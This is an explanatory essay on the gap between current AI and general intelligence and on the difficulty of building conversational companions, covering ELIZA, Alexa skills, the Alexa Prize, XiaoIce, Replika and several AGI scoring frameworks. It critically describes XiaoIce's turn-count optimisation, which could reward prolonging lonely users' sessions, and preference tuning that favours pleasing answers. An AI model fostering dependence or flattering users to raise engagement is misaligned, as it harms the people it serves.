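# How far current AI is from general intelligence, and why conversational companions are hard to build

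## What narrow systems, general intelligence and companions are

Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) is software that talks with a person in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Such programs date from the 1960s, and for about fifty years each could do only a few things. The systems that companies sell in 2026 write software, prove theorems and talk about almost any subject. Researchers disagree on whether these systems are already artificial general intelligence (AGI), are close to it, or are still decades away from it.

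People also turn to such systems for company, and keeping someone company takes more conversational skill than answering questions. A companion has to remember what a person told it months ago, notice a bad mood, reply at the right moment and sometimes disagree. The subjects of general intelligence and companionship overlap most in memory. A companion needs lasting memory, and critics often say current AI lacks it.

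### Scripts and commands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, the first famous chatbot. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program scans a typed sentence for keywords, each of which has a list of templates. For example, in the sentence "It seems that you hate me", the keyword "you" has a template that matches any sentence containing "you" followed later by "me". The template splits the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A rule attached to the template then drops the first part and places "hate" in the reply "What makes you think I hate you". The program doesn't examine the word "hate" and would treat any other word in its place the same way. When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

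The only serious scripts at the time cast ELIZA as a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the knowledge and insight. Weizenbaum's point applies to every later companion, since a person's sense of being understood is weak evidence that the companion understands them.

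Siri and Alexa, the voice assistants of the 2010s, responded to commands. *Siri*, a 2009 talk abstract on the website of Tom Gruber, one of Siri's founders, lists booking a restaurant, getting show tickets and inviting a friend as example tasks. *Active input elicitation by intelligent automated assistant*, a patent by Gruber, Bastea-Forte and colleagues (2014), describes software that compares the words of a request with a set of predefined domains, each covering one area of service. Apple bought Siri in 2010 and built it into the iPhone about a year later. Amazon, Microsoft and Google largely followed the same approach, according to *Intelligent UI*, also on Gruber's website, though this is a founder's view of his rivals.

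*Just ASK*, a paper by Amazon engineers (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), describes how outside developers add "skills" to Alexa. A developer lists the *intents* a user may have, the *slots* that hold the particulars, and some sample sentences. One example in the paper is a horoscope skill. Suppose a user says, "Give me my horoscope for tomorrow." Speech recognition converts the sound into text. Language software matches the text to the intent GetHoroscope and fills the Date slot with "tomorrow". Alexa sends this structured request to the developer's web service, which looks up the horoscope and returns a sentence. A speech synthesiser then reads the sentence aloud. The intent works like a function in a computer program, and the slot works like its argument: GetHoroscope(Date = tomorrow).

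By November 2017, developers had released more than 25,000 Alexa skills. Each new skill added a function but did not improve the others. Users could not reach Alexa's own functions until the running skill closed. If someone had answered the horoscope with "That worries me, my sister has surgery tomorrow," no intent would have matched. Such software is called *narrow AI* because it does one kind of task well but cannot transfer that ability to others.

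### How a present-day system produces a reply

A *large language model* is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then adjust so that it follows instructions. During training, the network receives the beginning of a passage from a vast collection of writing and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The training software then shifts the network's *weights*, the numbers that hold what it learned, to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. In symbols, training lowers the total of −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the fragment at position t and w₁ … wₜ₋₁ is the text before it. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold a good deal of grammar, fact and common patterns of argument, because all of these help to predict what comes next.

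Further training then fits the model to a purpose. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) describes an example that is small by current standards. Amazon's engineers further trained language models with 5 billion and 20 billion weights on 1.5 terabytes of conversational data, then tuned them on smaller sets of dialogues, including one built around empathy and another around persuasion.

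Companies also adjust their models to human preferences. Usually, raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict the raters' choices, and developers then train the main model further to give answers that this network scores highly. The resulting model tends to give answers that people like, which may not be the answers that are good for them. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

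Companies normally leave a model's weights fixed after release, so a user who spends an evening describing her family to the model does not change them. The model can take new information into account only if it is in the *context window*, the text the model can process at one time. At each turn, the software feeds in the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and the model generates a reply fragment by fragment. Two years of daily conversation can exceed the window, so many products keep notes outside the model and paste the relevant ones back in, a method called *retrieval memory*.

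The software around the model, its *harness*, gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. If the model writes a request for a web search in an agreed format, the harness runs the search, adds the results to the context window and calls the model again. It can repeat this cycle many times before the user sees an answer. When people say an AI "looked something up" or "worked on a problem overnight", they are describing a model and a harness together.

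This complicates any claim about how intelligent a model is. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the system as a whole, because companies often keep its inner workings secret and the parts may not separate cleanly. One drawback, they admit, is that the intelligence testers attribute to a model will then depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

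### No longer narrow, not thereby general

Developers don't have to write a GetHoroscope intent for a language model. The remark about the sister's surgery is more text in the context window, and the model will reply to it. Johnston and colleagues report that teams in Amazon's 2023 contest for student-built chatbots used language models to write search queries, sort requests by topic and intent, judge the quality of dialogues and steer the conversation. In many of the bots, one large model with an elaborate prompt replaced a set of components that had each handled a single topic. Such a system is not narrow AI in the sense that Alexa's skills are.

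General intelligence requires more than covering a wide range of topics. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a 1997 paper. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any part of a job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which came out in 2007 under that title. Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is one of Burnell's co-authors, so this part of the history comes from a participant.

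Gubrud asked whether a machine could stand in for a person, and a machine with enough skill already in its weights might do so. The definition in Goertzel's book instead requires that systems have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and that they can learn to solve problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". The learning requirement is difficult to apply to language models with fixed weights. A model can play a new game competently by using an explanation in its context window, but it loses the rules once the explanation leaves the window, unless the harness has kept a note. Experts disagree on whether this counts as learning.

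As a working definition, AGI is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities. The exact threshold is disputed, and Legg uses a separate term, *minimal AGI*, for AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition. They think a system with a serious weakness in even one will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage. If they are right, an AI could talk fluently on every subject and still be well short of AGI.

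### Assistants and companions

An *assistant* is a conversational system that completes tasks for a user. A *companion* is meant to sustain a relationship with one person over time. The same language model can run either, but they succeed in different ways. An assistant that books the right table in two exchanges has done better than one that needs ten. A companion often has no task to complete, so nothing shows that a conversation is finished or a reply is correct. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking a system what it thinks of Barack Obama, a question with hundreds of reasonable replies. According to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), a social chatbot exists to meet needs for communication, affection and belonging, so it must also recognise emotion and follow how it changes during a conversation.

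The Alexa Prize, which Amazon announced in September 2016, was a public contest in open-ended conversation. University teams built "socialbots" to chat with Alexa's users about topics such as films, sport and politics. Ram and colleagues report that a user who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of the bots at random and afterwards rated it on a five-star scale. The goal was a coherent and engaging conversation of 20 minutes. Amazon decided against the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human, and users knew they were talking to a machine.

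Fifteen bots went live in 2017. By the end of the semifinals, they averaged 2.87 stars, and half of their conversations ended within 1 minute 35 seconds. The three finalists did better, but only a tenth of their conversations lasted longer than 8 minutes 8 seconds. Amazon acknowledged that none of the bots met the goal. The next year's winner, from the University of California, Davis, averaged 9 minutes 59 seconds per conversation and scored 3.1 out of 5 with independent judges, according to Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California, Davis*.

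The fifth contest, in 2023, offered a $1 million research grant to the first team whose bot met two conditions. According to Amazon Science, a panel of judges had to score the bot at least 4.0 out of 5 and find that at least two-thirds of their conversations with it stayed coherent and engaging for 20 minutes or more. The trade report *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023) noted that no team had succeeded in that contest or any earlier one.

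By then, language models had made hand-written dialogue unnecessary, and Johnston and colleagues found bots competing well without it for the first time in the contest's history. Yet users gave lower ratings across the board than in the previous contest, and Johnston and colleagues point to public chatbots, which had raised expectations. At the start of the finals, the best weekly rating was 3.50, and a tenth of conversations lasted longer than 9 minutes 8 seconds. On devices with a screen, a tenth lasted longer than 14 minutes 27 seconds.

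The remaining faults mostly concerned how the bots behaved as companions. Replies were slow, and many teams settled for smaller models partly to speed them up. Bots changed the subject before the user was ready, contradicted themselves, and could adapt little to individual users between sessions. The models of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026, so the missed target is weak evidence of what a current system would achieve. Amazon has since moved its university teams to other work. In its *Call for Proposals* for the contest that runs to October 2026, it asks for trusted software agents.

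Microsoft released XiaoIce ("Little Ice") in China in May 2014, having designed it from the start for users to become attached to. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) states that its primary goal is to be an AI companion with which users form long-term emotional connections, and distinguishes it from Siri and Alexa on that basis. The designers gave it the character of an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, affectionate and funny. They chose this character after analyzing millions of users' conversations and finding that the people whose manner they considered desirable were mostly young women.

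A companion has no task success rate, so Zhou and colleagues measured XiaoIce by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in one sitting. They treated conversation as a sequence of decisions. At each turn, a top-level policy selects a skill, such as general chat, talk about music or ticket booking, and that skill chooses the reply. The user's response supplies the reward, and the designers look for the policy with the highest expected CPS. By Microsoft's own figures, XiaoIce averaged 23 turns, more than other chatbots or even conversations between people, and had over 660 million users, counting everyone who had subscribed.

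Zhou and colleagues foresaw that a bot could prolong a session with remarks like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" They therefore averaged CPS over one to six months, reasoning that users would stop returning to a boring bot. They also kept useful skills that shorten conversations in the short term, because those skills build trust. Averaging over months addresses dullness, but it doesn't protect a lonely user who keeps talking because he has nobody else, and his long sessions would count as success. In one sample record, a man went from trying out XiaoIce's functions to seeking it out first whenever he needed to talk, including on the day a woman turned him down. This took about two months. The record shows that he became attached, but a turn count cannot show whether he was better off.

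Luka released Replika in November 2017, and it became one of the first widely known companion apps. According to Lyons-Cunha's *AI Companions Are on the Rise, Offering Intimacy That Feels Real*, it grew out of its founder's attempt to reach a dead friend through simulated conversation. Replika talks with users about whatever they like and draws on earlier exchanges to shape later ones. It runs mainly on AI but also uses some pre-written responses, as ELIZA did. Its users have formed deep attachments, and people have argued publicly about emotional dependence on the app since its early days.

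In late 2026 the best-known general assistants are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The November 2025 version of Lyons-Cunha's list of companions includes Replika, XiaoIce, Character.AI (where users design and share their own characters) and ElliQ (a talking tabletop device for lonely older people). Grok belongs in both groups because xAI added companion characters to it in July 2025, including Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character, and Bad Rudi, a red panda who insults the user.

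## How the distance to general intelligence is measured

How far a chatbot is from general intelligence depends on the measure used. Researchers have mainly used four: how well a system performs compared with people and over how wide a range of tasks, which mental abilities it has, how much paid work it could do, and how quickly it learns new skills. A system may do well on one measure and badly on another, so two experts can agree about everything it does and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent.

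### Performance and breadth

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, compared nine existing definitions of AGI before proposing their own scheme. They rejected the Turing test because language models already pass some versions of it, and because in practice it often shows how easy it is to fool people. They rejected consciousness as a criterion because scientists don't agree on how to detect it. Their scheme classifies systems by what they can do, leaving out physical tasks. A system doesn't have to be in use to qualify, but it must be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help.

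The scheme grades performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. Each level has a narrow version and a general one.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
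| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (a grammar checker) | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo (a Go player) | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (a predictor of protein structures) | None |

A system's general level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the best language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but their mathematics and factual accuracy were still at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI came closest to most earlier ideas of AGI.

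That classification is three years old, and mathematics is no longer a weak spot. Updating it is difficult because it depends on performance across "most" tasks, and Morris and colleagues did not supply a standard set. A system that reaches the median on most of one list may miss it on most of another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed a finer scale for breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the DeepMind scheme offers only "narrow" and "general", and replaced these with five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, which leaves both to DeepMind, a company that builds the systems in question.

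### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues liked that economic value can be measured, but pointed out that some abilities we associate with intelligence, including emotional intelligence, have no clear price. A capable system might also earn nothing because the law or public opinion prevents its use.

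Other versions measure money directly. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered treating $100 billion in profit as the mark of AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) objected in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. OpenAI's five-step scale of 2024 includes a step for AI that does the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) noted that DeepMind's levels have no equivalent step. Time horizons also measure work, but by how many hours long a task a model can complete is, rather than by dollars.

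Economic measures are useful for forecasting unemployment but of little use for evaluating companions. Subscription income, like XiaoIce's turn count, shows that users want the product but not whether it does them good.

### Learning new skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that a high score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to compare systems) demonstrates skill and not intelligence. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), his reason was that developers can give a system skill by using enough training data, which doesn't imply that it has any general ability to reason. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after fifty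 games and the other after fifty thousand. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

DeepMind trained a network to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, at what researchers called human level. *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019) reports that even changing the screen's brightness made the network play much worse, while people hardly notice such a change. The paper proposes reserving the term "human-level" for tests in which a system must learn from few examples and handle conditions and tasks it did not meet in training. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, includes efficiency in its score. An AI that needs 100 steps where a person needs 10 earns 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*.

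Chollet's measure of intelligence, how efficiently a system learns new skills, also suits companions. A companion has to learn about each new user almost from nothing, because her family, her jokes and the subjects that upset her are not in its training data. If it has to be told about her divorce twenty times before it stops asking about her husband, general knowledge won't make up for that.

### Ten abilities and a total

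*A Definition of AGI* was published in October 2025 by 33 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. To measure this, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. The theory grew out of about a century of research in which psychologists gave people many mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores tend to rise and fall together. The resulting clusters are the theory's broad abilities, and each contains several narrower ones.

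Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of these abilities for machines and gave each 10% of the total. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
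| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each row is the sum of scores for narrower abilities. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what another person knows, believes or feels), half marks for induction, and none for adaptation. The example of an adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player must work out an unstated rule from being told whether each move was right. In retrieval, both models produced ideas and associations fluently but scored zero for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place.

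The two zeros for storing long-term memories are the most striking result. The items are ordinary tasks, such as recalling the name of someone you met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel you read yesterday, or a shopping list. Hendrycks and colleagues know that products work around this problem with long context windows and searchable notes. They call these methods "capability contortions", meaning that a strength compensates for a missing ability, and argue that the methods fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

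Burnell and colleagues would score memory differently. They recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools, and they deliberately leave open how it remembers, looking instead at how much it retains, for how long and how accurately. By their standard, a chatbot that correctly retrieved yesterday's name from its notes would presumably get some credit. The zero therefore reflects both GPT-5's limitations and a choice about what counts as memory.

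The total is also less exact than it looks. The test is a set of task descriptions that anyone can apply by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may reach different estimates. The examples are specific to English, and other weights would be defensible. A 30-point gap, like the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, would probably remain if someone else did the grading, but a three-point gap might not.

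The figures are also old. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has released several newer models since then, so 57% is not a reliable figure for late 2026. When the paper came out, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, because hallucination and continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skill after release) remained unsolved.

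### How to add up an uneven profile

The total of 57% comes from adding the ten scores, which is the same as averaging the percentages 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so GPT-5's perfect marks in mathematics offset its lack of memory.

One alternative is to score a system by its weakest ability, which gives GPT-5 a score of 0%. Another is to use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten percentages. This also gives 0%, because a single zero makes the product zero.

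Suppose OpenAI gave GPT-5 a perfect long-term memory and changed nothing else. How much progress this would appear to be depends on the scoring rule. The average would rise only ten points, to 67%. The weakest-link score would rise from 0% to 30%, with speed as the new weakest ability, and the geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 61%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) places all these rules on one scale using the generalised mean, ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p), where the s values are the scores and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. For a system with two abilities, scored at 100 and 25, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 62.5. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, 50. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, 40, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lower score, 25.

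Fourati averaged the results over the whole range of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single value, which gave GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5 rather than 57%.) His main argument comes from human psychology. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and a limit in a basic process such as working memory can hold back reasoning. If abilities depend on each other in this way, a system that fails completely at one of them is not general, whatever its average.

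The argument has some force, but the exact figure of 24% deserves little weight. The formula breaks down when a score is zero and p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaced each zero with a tiny positive number. His table therefore gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, when the true value is 0%. A replacement a thousand times smaller would halve that 16%. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to the roughly 18% and 10% that two versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by accident.

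GPT-5 has some of these abilities without others, so their interdependence in people doesn't settle the matter for machines either. How much one ability can compensate for the lack of another depends on the task. A program that proves a theorem in one session may not need to remember last week, but a companion does, and skill at calculus doesn't make up for forgetting a user's bereavement. Hendrycks and colleagues concede the general point, warning that a system with a total score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for every ability alongside the total.

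### What a companion needs from the list

Four items on the list closely match what a companion needs to do. *Personalization adherence* means applying a person's preferences and corrections consistently over time, without a reminder. *Episodic context recall* means remembering an event along with where, when and how it happened. Both belong to long-term memory storage, and GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 and 0 out of 3, respectively, on the groups that contain them. It did much better on the other two, with 2 out of 2 for theory of mind and 2 out of 3 for voice. The voice group includes *natural conversation*, which means keeping talk flowing without long delays or too many interruptions.

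The full marks for theory of mind need some caution, because the sample question gives the model the relevant facts. A can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the model must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. A companion has to work out what its user believes or feels without being given the facts, often from a short message or a change of tone. Hendrycks and colleagues cover other social skills elsewhere in the test, such as cognitive empathy under common sense and reading facial expressions under vision.

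The four groups together carry 12 of the 100 points, so a system could score zero on all of them and still reach 88%. A reader who takes 88% to mean "nearly human" would expect a far better companion than such a system could be, although the total was not meant to measure companionship.

### Percentiles instead of points

Burnell and colleagues published DeepMind's newer framework in March 2026. They argue that earlier tests, including those of Chollet and Hendrycks, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their framework lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several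 of the basic ones.

The framework lists learning and memory separately because a system can fail at one without failing at the other. When a user says she has moved to Leeds, a companion that never takes this in has failed at learning, and one that knows it on Monday but has forgotten it by Friday has failed at memory. The framework also lists forgetting as an ability, since a good memory drops what is wrong or out of date, such as her old address.

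Testing has three stages. First, evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be *held out* (kept private so that developers cannot train on them), and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people attempts the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, including web search if the AI is allowed to use it. Third, the evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. For example, a system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at social cognition. These figures, with their margins of uncertainty, form its cognitive profile.

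The profile has an advantage over the points used by Hendrycks and colleagues, because a percentile shows where a system stands among real people. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of averaging by not combining the ten percentiles into a total. They treat a result below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten faculties would do at least as well as half of the sample on each one.

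So far this is a plan. Burnell and colleagues profiled three invented systems and scored no real model. They report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public, so models may have seen the answers. Researchers therefore cannot yet draw a reliable profile of learning and social cognition, two of the faculties that matter most to a companion. The link between each faculty and performance in daily life also still needs experimental support. The ten faculties leave out what DeepMind calls propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do, so a profile could miss that a companion able to disagree with its user rarely does.

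### Whether "human-level" means anything

Every measure described so far, except profit, compares machines with people, and critics doubt that the comparison has a fixed meaning. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) gives two reasons. People differ enormously in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, so there is no single human level to reach. People also aren't strictly general, since they are adapted to a particular range of tasks and fail at large sums that a cheap calculator gets right.

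The definitions support the first complaint. Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults, Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with a well-educated adult, and Legg's definition of minimal AGI uses a typical person. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A translation system could easily outdo the typical adult, who speaks no second language well, but fall short of the median translator. It would then be human-level by one definition and not by another.

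DeepMind responds by specifying which humans to compare against. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Others may prefer a different group, but they can still check a claim such as "better than 60% of this sample on these tasks." This also makes the second complaint much weaker, because the comparison only requires a system to match people on the chosen tasks, which is informative even if people are not good at everything.

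Majumdar has the stronger case on the remaining issue, the choice of tasks. He defines the generality of a system A as G(A; B) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], which is the system's average performance Π on tasks τ drawn at random from a stated mix, within a budget B of computing power, time and tools. The result depends on the mix. For example, a chatbot that answers every exam question correctly but remembers nothing from one day to the next would score 0.9 if nine tasks in ten were exam questions and the tenth required remembering yesterday's conversation, and 0.1 if the proportions were reversed.

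Majumdar concludes that a claim to have built AGI is undefined until someone states the tasks, the measure and the budget. This does not rule out measurement, and Burnell and colleagues meet much of the requirement by specifying their faculties, their sample and the test conditions. They cannot show that their ten faculties are the right mix for every purpose, and they describe the list as a starting point. Someone choosing a research assistant and someone choosing a companion for an elderly parent could reasonably disagree about how close a system with the same profile is to what they need.

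## The view that general intelligence is here or a few years away

In the autumn of 2026, several AI company leaders said AGI had arrived or would arrive within about three years. Most did not say which measure they were using. Some were talking about a model OpenAI had just released, others about models nobody had built yet. Elon Musk went further and spoke of *superintelligence*, which usually means AI far more capable than people.

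### Those who say it has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In his fuller remarks, he said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition.

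Before Astra came out, Brockman said in an interview transcribed in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that he expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be "jagged", or uneven, but would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This view of AGI helps explain why he put so much emphasis on Astra's ability to operate a computer by itself.

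Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. His post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI used to train Astra (Roytburg, 2026). Huang had declared that AGI was here once before, and TechSpot (2026) remarked that both times he sounded as if he were selling chips. Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

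NDTV (2026) reports that Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, claimed in November that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced by an Anthropic mathematician showed that superintelligence had arrived. It also reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars.

### Those who expect it soon

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away (late 2028 to late 2029). "It's soon," he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine. According to the Free Press Journal (2026), he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a severe test of AGI, he has proposed training a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

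Hassabis's forecast has shortened quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces it from five to ten years in December 2025, to about 2030 or sooner in May 2026, to two to three years now. News outlets disagree about some of the estimates in between, but in ten months the near end of his range moved about two years earlier and the far end about six. Hassabis has also admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject seriously, so part of the change may be in how he talks.

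Shane Legg's estimate has moved less. He long gave roughly even odds of AGI by 2028, and in November 2026 he reportedly put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. Minimal AGI means matching a typical person, which is a much lower bar than rediscovering general relativity.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to a second-hand report in the Free Press Journal. That means between January 2027 and January 2028, which is earlier than Hassabis's date, even though outdoing almost everyone is harder than matching a typical person. The three men name similar years for different achievements, so their forecasts agree less than they seem to.

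### Breadth, trends and AI that helps to build AI

The first argument for this view is the breadth of what AI can now do. At the launch, OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. One model did all four tasks, so it is hard to call Astra narrow.

It is less clear how reliably Astra does such work. It can attempt nearly any task on a screen, but it often fails to finish. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's own figures. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which asks a model to carry out a workflow with many steps.

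The second part of the argument is that capability has risen steadily and will probably keep rising. Its supporters often use capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number. As a small example, the total that Hendrycks and colleagues calculated rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). At that rate, a model would gain the remaining 43 points in about three and a half years and reach 100% in early 2029, which is within Hassabis's range.

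Two scores are not enough to show that progress is linear, however, and the remaining 43 points may be harder to gain. Ten of them are for storing long-term memories, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, so extending the trend gives no date for gaining those points.

The third part is that AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. OpenAI said Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models. If each generation helps build the next, progress could be faster than past trends suggest.

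How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work it takes over. If it did a quarter of the work instantly, people would still do the other three-quarters at the old speed, so research would go only about 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75). In general, if AI does a share s of the work instantly, the speed-up is 1/(1 − s). Doing half the work doubles the speed, and doing 90% makes research ten times as fast. Dramatic gains require AI to do nearly all of the research, including the least routine parts, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Even then, experiments that occupy computers for weeks would limit the speed-up.

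### The evidence from mathematics

The most impressive evidence for this view comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. With so few points left to gain, the test can hardly distinguish Astra from a better model. Its problems also have known answers, so a high score doesn't show that a system can discover new mathematics.

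Other results from 2026 do show that. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI announced in May that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem resolved this way. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In October it published hundreds of results at once. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

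Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. The function also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, so it carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers and look for its zeros, the points where it equals 0. Some zeros are at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2.

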